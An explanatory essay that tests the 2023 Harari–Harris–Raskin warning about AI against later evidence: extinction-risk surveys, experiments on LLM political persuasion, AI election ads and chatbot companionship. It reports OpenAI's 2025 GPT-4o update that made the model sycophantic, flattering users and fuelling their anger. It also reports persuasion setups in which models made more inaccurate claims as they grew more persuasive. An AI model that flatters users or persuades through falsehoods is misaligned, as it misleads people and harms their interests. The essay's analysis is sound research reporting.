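# Harari, Harris and Raskin's 2023 warning about AI and language, checked against events

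## What the essay argued and the evidence it rested on

*You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* is a New York Times guest essay about artificial intelligence by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, published on 24 March 2023. Harari is a historian who wrote the bestsellers *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus*. Harris and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit best known for its campaign against the design of social media, and Harris had earlier pushed for design ethics at Google. The title alludes to the film *The Matrix*, whose hero can take a blue pill and return to a comfortable illusion or take a red one and see the real world. In its full form it adds that the blue pills have run out. The print edition used a plainer headline, "If We Don't Master A.I., It Will Master Us."

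The essay appeared ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, which is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce language. Microsoft, Google and others had been racing to offer new AI tools since OpenAI released ChatGPT the previous November, as Mollman (2023) reported in *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'*, published in Fortune the afternoon the essay appeared. The essay mainly addressed deployment, the release of such systems to the public, and said less about building them.

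### The argument and its claims

Harari, Harris and Raskin argue that language is "the operating system of human culture," because laws, money, gods and nations exist because people talk about them. AI has now mastered language, they say, so it can "hack" that operating system by exploiting people's weaknesses, forming intimate relationships with them, and mass-producing its own stories, images, laws and policies. People see reality through their culture, so a machine that makes the culture can shape what they take to be real, without robots or brain implants. They describe democracy as a conversation that breaks down once AI has hacked the language it depends on. They therefore urge world leaders to "buy time" to modernize their institutions before daily life depends on AI.

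The argument depends mainly on two of these steps, from producing language to steering the people who hear it, and from steering people to breaking a democracy. Harari and colleagues gave little evidence for either. They also hedged some claims much more than others, which matters when holding them to what they wrote.

| Claim | How the authors hedged it |
|---|---|
| Half of the researchers in a survey saw a 10 percent or greater chance of human extinction from AI | No hedge |
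| AI tools are gaining capabilities at "exponential speed" | No hedge |
| AI can "hack and manipulate the operating system of civilization" | No hedge; AI can do it "now" |
| AI exploits human weaknesses "with superhuman efficiency" and knows how to form intimate relationships | Taken for granted inside a question ("What would it mean…?") |
| AI absorbs human culture and floods it with new works | "could" |
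| Humans no longer run the US presidential race | "might", by 2028 |
| People live inside the "hallucinations" of a nonhuman intelligence | "will", "soon" |
| AI gets people to shoot one another by telling them the right story | "could" |
| The AI behind social media increased polarization, undermined mental health and "unraveled democracy" | No hedge |
| Democracy becomes untenable once AI has hacked language | No hedge on the outcome, no date |
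| Uncontrolled deployment makes the West lose to China | "could" |

The essay hedges mainly its claims about the future. It states most of its claims about the past and present, which readers could have checked in 2023, without hedging. The claim about superhuman manipulation is the least explicit, because it comes in a question that assumes the ability without quite asserting it. Only one line gives a date: "By 2028, the U.S. presidential race might no longer be run by humans."

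### The survey behind the airplane

Harari, Harris and Raskin opened by asking whether readers would board an airplane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of a crash that would kill everyone aboard. They wrote that over 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had answered a survey in 2022, and that half of them put the chance of human extinction from AI, or of something similarly permanent and severe, at 10 percent or more.

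The source is the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace leads its surveys. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It got 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17 percent. The survey selected people for having published at these conferences, not for eminence or a job at a leading company, so the essay's description of them was wrong from the start.

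To keep the questionnaire short, Grace's team gave each participant a random subset of the questions. In one broad question, participants supposed that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 percent. Smaller groups answered two narrower questions. The median probability they gave for "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was also 5 percent. The median for the same outcome arising from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was 10 percent.

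The essay's famous figure comes from the question about losing control, but its wording is closer to the general question, where the median was half as high. Extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one way for AI to cause extinction. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), Grace called the result "weirdly" high. The group suggested that the gap may be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or that a specific story may have felt more likely than a general one, which is a well-known error of judgment.

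Critics objected that few people had answered the question. Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, pointed out that 162 people had answered the control question, which he called a response rate of four percent, and that 81 of them had said 10 percent or more. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had also counted 81 in a fact-check of the claim. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, quoted Mitchell's count in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She added that the questions were vague and had no time frame, that no journal had published the survey, and that much of AI Impacts' money came from organizations that already worried about extinction from AI. She also asked the Times for a correction.

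The essay's "half of over 700" should have been half of 162. But the critics' four percent figure is also wrong, because it counts people who never saw the question as having declined to answer it. Grace pointed out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, published in October 2025, that a random subset of respondents is a fair sample of all respondents. In the 2023 round, an average of 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it. With 162 answers, the sampling error around one half is about eight percentage points either way, which is wide but usable. The critics also passed over a result that supports the essay. Of the 559 people who answered the broad question, 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

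A much larger survey in October 2023 nearly settled whether the figure was a fluke. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the questions with researchers who had published in six venues instead of two, and 2,778 took part. The results appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025.

| Question | 2022: answers | 2022: median | 2022: share giving 10% or more | 2023: answers | 2023: median | 2023: share giving 10% or more |
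|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 559 | 5% | 48% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 149 | 5% | – | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 50% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances within 100 years | – | – | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The result for the question the essay relied on barely changed with four times as many answers, but the share for the broad question fell by ten percentage points. "Half of AI researchers" is therefore right for one wording and somewhat too high for the others. "Two in five to one half" would have covered all of them.

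It is harder to tell whether the people who replied resemble those who didn't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported several researchers' objections to the 2023 round. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, read the questions and declined to take part because many seemed to come from the perspective of people who expect doom. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. The data partly address these concerns. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes. AI Impacts found that the median estimate for extinction or similar was also 5 percent among respondents who had given the social effects of very advanced AI little or no thought, and who had no obvious cause to promote.

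Selection can distort such numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject a version of the general question, and the median answer before the talk was around 50 percent. No median answer to the general question in the AI Impacts surveys was close to that.

A deeper problem is that nobody has a method for producing a number like 10 percent, so it is unclear what the number means. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa made this his first complaint in a long Twitter thread the day after the essay appeared. Giansiracusa (2023) called the airplane comparison "wildly misleading" because flight safety rests on well-understood physics and extensive data, while the AI estimates are "just made-up numbers." Sundin added that there was no airplane yet, and that the survey was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety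 of a jumbo jet.

Giansiracusa is right about the comparison, because an engineer who reports a 10 percent chance of a crash can point to failure rates, while the survey's respondents had none. Grace also warned against treating the forecasts as highly reliable. There is evidence, too, that answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an earlier forecasting study, people who saw examples of rare events and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than others did. AI Impacts replied that only one study had found this effect. The airplane comparison is also misleading because everyone aboard dies in the crash, while the survey's questions also covered permanent disempowerment.

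Giansiracusa's second complaint was that AI experts gain when the public thinks their products are enormously powerful. That motive fits company executives better than the thousands of conference authors, many of them academics, who answered an emailed questionnaire. The suspicion persisted into 2026, when Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Some readers took his estimate as fear marketing shortly before the company's stock market listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

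Newer surveys ask different questions, and none of them replaces the old figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports an expert panel's forecasts from May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that, before 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimate was 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. The rapid-progress estimate matches the essay's figure, but for a lesser disaster than extinction and with a deadline and a clear threshold.

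Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* described a University College London survey that asked researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI. Only 3.4 percent of 3,718 answers named existential risk, against 8.8 percent for misinformation and 10.6 percent for malicious use. This doesn't contradict the other surveys, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about something likelier. But it suggests that extinction was an odd place for Harari, Harris and Raskin to start. The rest of their essay is about manipulation and culture, and they never explained how a hacked culture would lead to extinction. In the 2023 survey, 79 percent of respondents thought that AI manipulating public opinion on a large scale deserved substantial or extreme concern. That figure would have suited their purpose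 better, but it wasn't available when they wrote the essay.

Opinion on how fast AI should progress may also have moved toward the authors' view. In 2023, 35 percent of respondents said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39 percent said faster progress would. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The questions differ too much to measure any shift.

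### Social media as the precedent

The essay's one historical argument was that "social media was the first contact between A.I. and humanity, and humanity lost." The AI was the ranking algorithm, which picks the posts each user sees according to what gets the most reaction. The essay argued that even this primitive AI was enough to polarize society and unravel democracy, and that large language models are the second contact.

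As evidence, Harari, Harris and Raskin linked to two Wall Street Journal stories about internal Facebook documents, one on political division and one on Instagram's effect on teenage girls, and to a poll in which 61 percent of Republicans still believed that Joe Biden had not won the 2020 election fairly. The documents show what the company knew or suspected. The poll shows that many Republicans held a false belief but not where they got it, and politicians and television had also been spreading it. Weiss-Blatt had the same objection to *The Social Dilemma*, the documentary featuring Harris, arguing that it presented causation as fact while the research was inconclusive.

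Harari, Harris and Raskin cited no comparison between people whose feeds an algorithm ranked and similar people whose feeds it did not, which would be needed to show that ranking algorithms did the damage. They stated "unraveled democracy" as settled fact, though it goes far beyond the evidence they linked to.

### The reception in 2023

The essay spread widely and annoyed many technology writers. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) collected reactions. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic called the piece "bananas", and the technology researcher Jathan Sadowski compared the authors to people telling scary stories with flashlights under their chins. But the journalists Anne Applebaum and Mehdi Hasan shared it with their large followings. When the reporter Kara Swisher confronted Harris in an interview about the extinction statistic, which rested on roughly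 150 answers, he replied, "Don't trust one survey." Mollman noted that the authors proposed no specific regulation or legislation. Harari and Harris also signed the open letter of the same month that asked for a six-month pause in AI development.

Giansiracusa agreed with the essay's conclusions. He praised its passages on social media and on democracy as a conversation, and said "Amen" to its demand that AI be deployed no faster than cultures can absorb it. But he answered "Nope" to the line about 2028, and he objected to what he saw as hype, which he considered free advertising for the companies under criticism.

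He objected mainly to the inference that an AI fluent in language would have power over people. GPT-4 could speak fluently, he wrote, but to manipulate people it would have to measure how its words affected them, and it couldn't. A politician at a rally watches the crowd and learns which lines work, and Google knows which advertisements a person is likely to click. A chatbot in March 2023 produced its text and never found out what the reader did next.

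## Persuasion, elections and the claim about 2028

Harari, Harris and Raskin did not separate the three steps by which fluent AI could break democracy. AI would have to change people's minds in conversation, it would have to hold those conversations with enough voters, and the changes of mind would have to damage elections or public debate. Since 2023, researchers have produced strong evidence about AI changing minds but very little about it reaching enough voters. Campaigns have spent heavily on AI, with no clear effect on who wins.

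### Changing minds in conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 large language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated statements about one of 707 political issues on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about nine minutes with one of the models, which was instructed to move them toward a particular position, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in percentage points.

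The effects were large for such a short chat. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points associated with each tenfold increase in training computing power. Post-training, which shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from text, could have a larger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Post-training aimed at persuasion raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and the choice of prompt by as much as 27 percent.

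That 27 percent came from telling the model to give people facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on drawing out personal experience, both did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points on average. To tailor it, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's starting opinions and their reasons for holding them, and in some versions their age, gender and party as well.

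The models' claims were often wrong, though. The team checked 466,769 of them and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

These experiments also bear on Giansiracusa's objection that chatbots cannot measure the effect of their words, because Hackenburg and colleagues built the feedback he said was missing. Using 56,283 conversations with known changes in opinion, they trained a second model to predict the change from the dialogue. At every turn the chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for openly available models but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. It lifted one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model.

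Giansiracusa was right about the chatbots of March 2023 but wrong about what persuasion requires. The small Llama model shifted people's opinions by 6 points before it was trained on any data about whose opinions had changed. Such data helps a weak model catch up, but a model can persuade without it. The data is also expensive to collect, since the researchers had to pay people to report their opinions. A chatbot talking to the public receives only what people type back. But a campaign could pay for such a survey once and then use the trained system on everyone else.

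Signing a petition is closer to voting than rating an opinion on a scale. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, with their real names and email addresses. The 14,779 participants were in the UK. They talked with a current model for about seven minutes, and a control group talked with AI about something nonpolitical. The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. It also raised average donations to the organisations behind the petitions by about eight pence.

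A strategy's success at changing opinions did not predict its success at getting signatures. The information strategy was the best of eight at raising support for the petition and the worst at getting people to sign it, though it still added 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix every technique added 23.7. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two kinds of effect in either experiment. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, and the effects on signing were all fairly similar. A sensible explanation for the difference is that opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who did.

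*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared how well four AI models and human advocates persuaded people. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a video of a human advocate. The chatbots' advantage was bigger on the minimum wage, 13.6 points against 5.9, but a technical fault had blanked out the human video, so the human figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study.

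The experiment compared a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate with a chatbot conversation that had a median of seven turns and 614 words. It did not test a human who could reply. On immigration, the chatbot's effect was about 50% larger than the video's. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were more persuasive in conversation than in their own written messages by roughly the same margin. The measures differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but much of the apparent gap between AI and humans may come from comparing a conversation with an ad.

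The role of facts in persuasion is also less clear in Chen and colleagues' results. When they reused the information prompt that had worked best in the 2025 experiments, it reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 points to 12.7 and made little difference to the other three models.

None of this looks much like exploiting our weaknesses "with superhuman efficiency." If AI persuaded people that way, knowing more about each person should have helped a lot, but it added less than half a point. The essay's phrase is still partly justified. With the information prompt, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, which is more than anyone can check in nine minutes, so a model that makes claims quickly and gets things wrong does take advantage of a human limit. A chatbot can also hold thousands of these conversations at once for very little money, which no team of canvassers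 can do. That is superhuman efficiency of a kind, but it comes from volume and has little to do with insight into people's weak spots.

The same ability can also correct false beliefs, a possibility Harari and colleagues did not consider. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, and that the drop lasted at least two months. The chatbot did this by answering the specific evidence each person gave for the theory.

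### Reaching enough voters

Everyone in these experiments had signed up for a survey and was paid, unlike voters at home. An illustration with made-up round numbers shows how much this difference matters.

Suppose 1 percent of 1,000,000 voters, or 10,000 people, have a persuasive conversation with an AI, and the effect is 10 points, meaning that 10 in every 100 switch sides. Then 1,000 people, or 0.1 percent of the electorate, change their view. If they all move from one candidate to the other, the margin shifts by 2,000 votes, which would change the result only in a very close race.

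| Share of voters reached | Effect of 5 points | Effect of 10 points | Effect of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 1% | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

The answer is the electorate times the reach times the effect, so doubling either the reach or the effect doubles it. But reach can vary far more. Measured effects mostly fall between 5 and 20 points, while reach could be almost nothing or half the country. The best post-training gain, 51 percent, would raise the 1,000 to about 1,500, while reaching 10 percent of voters would raise it to 10,000.

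Ten points is also a generous estimate of the effect on an election. An average shift of 10 on a scale of 0 to 100 can happen without anyone crossing the midpoint, and most of the effect fades within a month. The experiments used policy questions and petitions, on which many people have no firm view, and it is harder to change people's minds about a presidential candidate. The opposing campaign can also buy the same chatbot, which could offset some of the effect.

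It is unclear how many voters would talk to such a machine without payment. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that getting people's attention may be the main bottleneck, more than finding the right technique. Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two turns with their full fee but stayed for seven on average, which is slight evidence the other way. Campaigns have started using AI for personalised outreach, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. A Republican operative quoted in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) expected AI agents to phone voters and argue with them, though this was still "on the horizon" in April 2026.

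Another route to changing an election is control of a popular chatbot, which should most worry the companies with the most users. People already ask chatbots about politics, so whoever controls a popular one already has a large audience. Chen and colleagues warn that a malicious actor who gained control of such a system could run a persuasion campaign on a huge scale. The actor would have to bias the chatbot's answers without anyone noticing, even though journalists and rivals test it constantly. Still, this route, shown in the bottom row of the table, needs the fewest extra assumptions to get from these experiments to a changed election.

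### The elections since 2023

The 2024 elections were the first big test, and the disaster that many people expected did not happen. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a robocall with a synthetic imitation of Joe Biden's voice. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls within days, and that 16 states passed laws on AI in elections. It concludes, as its title indicates, that the American campaign was not an AI election.

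Much of the AI material elsewhere was not meant to deceive. NPR (2024) described a video by the Indonesian party Golkar that showed Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. This was a deepfake, an AI-made recording of a real person saying something they never said, but few viewers can have thought he was alive. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

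Romania's 2024 presidential election, the apparent exception, is closer to the essay's complaint about social media than to its fears about language models. That December, the country's Constitutional Court annulled the first round, which the far-right outsider Călin Georgescu had won. The ruling mentioned opaque use of AI, but the declassified intelligence behind it mostly concerned coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers.

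In the United States, substantial spending on AI-made political ads came only with the 2026 midterms. Shuham's *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, put spending on such ads in the 2024 elections at $50,000. The figures for the 2026 midterms come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) and, for October, from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

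| Count in 2026 | AI-made ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | at least $137 million |

After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gave a higher total and attributed 90 percent of the ads to groups affiliated with the Republicans. These are minimum figures because the Wesleyan Media Project finds the ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own staff's observations, so it misses AI that nobody notices. But it also includes ads that AI merely "enhanced." The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put all ad spending for the cycle above $7 billion by the end of October, so $187 million is less than 3 percent of that spending.

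Many of the ads were jokes. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) mentions ads showing a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles as Batman and a candidate for governor of California as a gladiator. Others were nastier. PolitiFact examined ads from Citizens for Sanity in which a lifelike AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, proclaimed that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist." Talarico responded with an ad labelled "Made by humans, not AI." *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no notice that AI had made them.

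Talarico won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for NPR that after heavy losses in the midterms, Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. The headline may well be right, but the results alone can't establish it. Republicans bought most of the AI ads, but a losing party can still run ads that work. Axios was already calling the party's congressional majorities "imperiled" in April, before most of the money was spent. Measuring the ads' effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see them. There is a little evidence that people dislike the format. Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, reported that consumers tended to prefer ads made by humans, though people can dislike an attack ad and still remember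 it when they vote.

The midterms hardly tested what the experiments had found. In the experiments, AI was most persuasive when it could answer people. Campaigns spent their $187 million on cheaper and stranger video ads, which run for 30 seconds and cannot answer anyone.

AI may harm public debate in a different way that vote totals would not show. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reported experts' concern that voters will start to doubt real recordings as well as believe fake ones. Someone NPR interviewed after the 2024 elections thought that people "just started to give up" on working out what was true. This comes closest to what Harari and colleagues meant when they called democracy a conversation that could break down. It is also the hardest part of their argument to test, because there is little evidence to show when people have given up.

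### Who runs a campaign

The essay attaches a date to only one claim, that by 2028 the US presidential race "might no longer be run by humans." This could mean that AI does most of the work of a campaign, or that AI decides what the candidate stands for, where the money goes, which voters to contact and what to tell them. The essay is about AI mastering humanity, so the claim should be judged on the second reading. On that reading, a campaign with no human staff would still be run by a human if the candidate chose the message.

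AI already does a fair amount of campaign work. Axios reported that Republican strategists use it to simulate how voters will react to events such as the war with Iran, and to scan millions of social media sites for shifts in opinion. Campaigns also use it to make ads and help personalise outreach. Democrats have been slower to adopt it, partly from concern about privacy and their own jobs. But in all these cases people choose the question, read the answer and decide what to do. People at Citizens for Sanity decided to attack Talarico, who decided to present his not using AI as a virtue. Federal candidates must also appear in their own television ads to say that they approve the message, which is a small legal obstacle to a race run without humans.

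Chen and colleagues cite measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the length of task that the best models can finish half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months for six years, and in November 2025 it was almost five hours of a skilled person's work. At that pace, it would reach about a month of full-time work by the election in November 2028. The tasks measured are not campaign tasks, and a 50% success rate is too low for running a campaign. Still, a campaign manager who can hand over a month of work at a time will be tempted to hand over some decisions too, such as how to spend the online ad budget, particularly if the other side seems to be doing so and winning.

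Giansiracusa's answer to the line about 2028 was "Nope." He is right so far in the sense that humans still make the decisions, and that will probably still be true on election day, 23 months from now. But Harari, Harris and Raskin wrote only that the change "might" happen, so his flat no was a bolder forecast than theirs. If they meant only that AI would do most of the campaign work, "Nope" already looks too confident.

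## Intimate relationships with chatbots, and machine-made culture

The persuasion experiments gave people under about ten minutes with a chatbot. Harari and colleagues also had in mind longer contact with an AI that knows "how to form intimate relationships with human beings." They did not explain how such relationships would form, or why a company would build a machine that formed them. The explanation turned out to be that companies trained chatbots partly on what users liked, and users liked chatbots that agreed with them.

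### How a chatbot becomes a companion

A chatbot is available at any hour and doesn't need support in return. When users bring it a problem and get a warm answer, they may click the thumbs-up button. The company uses those clicks in post-training, which makes similar answers more likely, so the next version agrees slightly more readily. Users come back, often with something more personal. This process can foster dependence even if nobody at the company intends it.

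OpenAI went through most of this loop by accident in April 2025. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' own interests. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

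OpenAI's checks mostly missed the problem. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. This user trial was unlikely to catch sycophancy because it measured approval, which the new reward signal had also been increasing. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users were happy with it. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

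The clicks gave OpenAI a crude version of the feedback that Giansiracusa had said chatbots lacked. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, believed it was the first time the company had added such a reward, and thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. Clicks may be enough to make a chatbot that people grow fond of, but they would be a poor guide for a propagandist because they don't show what someone did after closing the app.

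The affection for GPT-4o outlived the rollback, so a bad update that lasted a few days can't explain it. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default that August and removed GPT-4o for most users, thousands protested, and one student told the chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." OpenAI restored the old model within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the protest's hashtag. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent complained about disrupted work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had chosen to join a public protest, so the 27 percent can't be applied to users in general. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a much larger set of posts and finds many arguments about users' rights and OpenAI's conduct alongside the personal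 stories.

OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, but the restored model had been available only to paying customers, so the share among people who could choose it was higher. Some users tried to build their own copies, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Campaigners in the #keep4o movement condemned the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset" in their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026).

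### How many people are attached

Estimates of companion use differ by a factor of more than 200, mainly because they count different things. One estimate at the high end comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third said that over the previous year they had turned to AI for emotional support, company or social contact. Eight percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. Far more of them used general-purpose chatbots than companion chatbots, which are designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant.

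Teenagers report more use of AI companions. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, 72 percent of US teenagers had tried one and about half used one at least a few times a month. This measure is broad too, and includes plenty of teenagers who were curious or bored. Shimabukuro (2026) makes the same complaint about an Elon University survey, noting that readers could easily mistake its 27 percent figure for the share of people who have an AI companion. But people may also underreport companionship. Shimabukuro notes that fewer than 12 percent of users of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, gave companionship as their main reason for using it, while more than 80 percent of the conversations that users donated to researchers involved a search for emotional or social support.

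OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the low-end estimate, that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The category covers only signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, but 0.15 percent of the 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would be 750,000 people. OpenAI warns that its detection of such rare conversations produces false alarms, and the clinicians it hired to grade the model's answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The estimate could be far too high or too low, and no outsider can check it.

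### What the trials found

Surveys usually can't show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. Only experiments that assign people at random can separate the two effects.

OpenAI had never studied users' attachment to ChatGPT before it joined MIT researchers for a month-long trial, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person at random to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

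The press reported the study's finding that the heaviest users ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how long to chat. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone whose month was going badly might both chat more and end up lonelier. The average participant became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. Random assignment produced only small differences. Personal conversations left people a little lonelier but a little less dependent on the chatbot than open-ended conversations did.

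Kirk and colleagues ran the better test of whether an AI can cause attachment. They built a "steering vector," a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or subtracted to make it colder. Their 2,028 participants each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised people's sadness at parting by 6 points on a 100-point scale, their sense of being understood by 10, and their wish for future AI companionship by almost 6. The warm versions were also more engaging, but their lead shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth. Across all versions, 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and warmth added one such case for every 23 people.

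Kirk and colleagues found neither benefit nor harm to emotional or social health from the warm versions. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put people off. The median model released in 2025 was a little over halfway between neutral and that peak, and models had been getting warmer each year, so companies could still increase attachment by continuing to make them warmer.

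This supports the essay's claim about intimacy better than anything Harari, Harris and Raskin had in 2023. People can become attached to an AI because of how it behaves, not just because of the sort of people they are. However, the attachment was mild, and four weeks of it didn't visibly hurt people.

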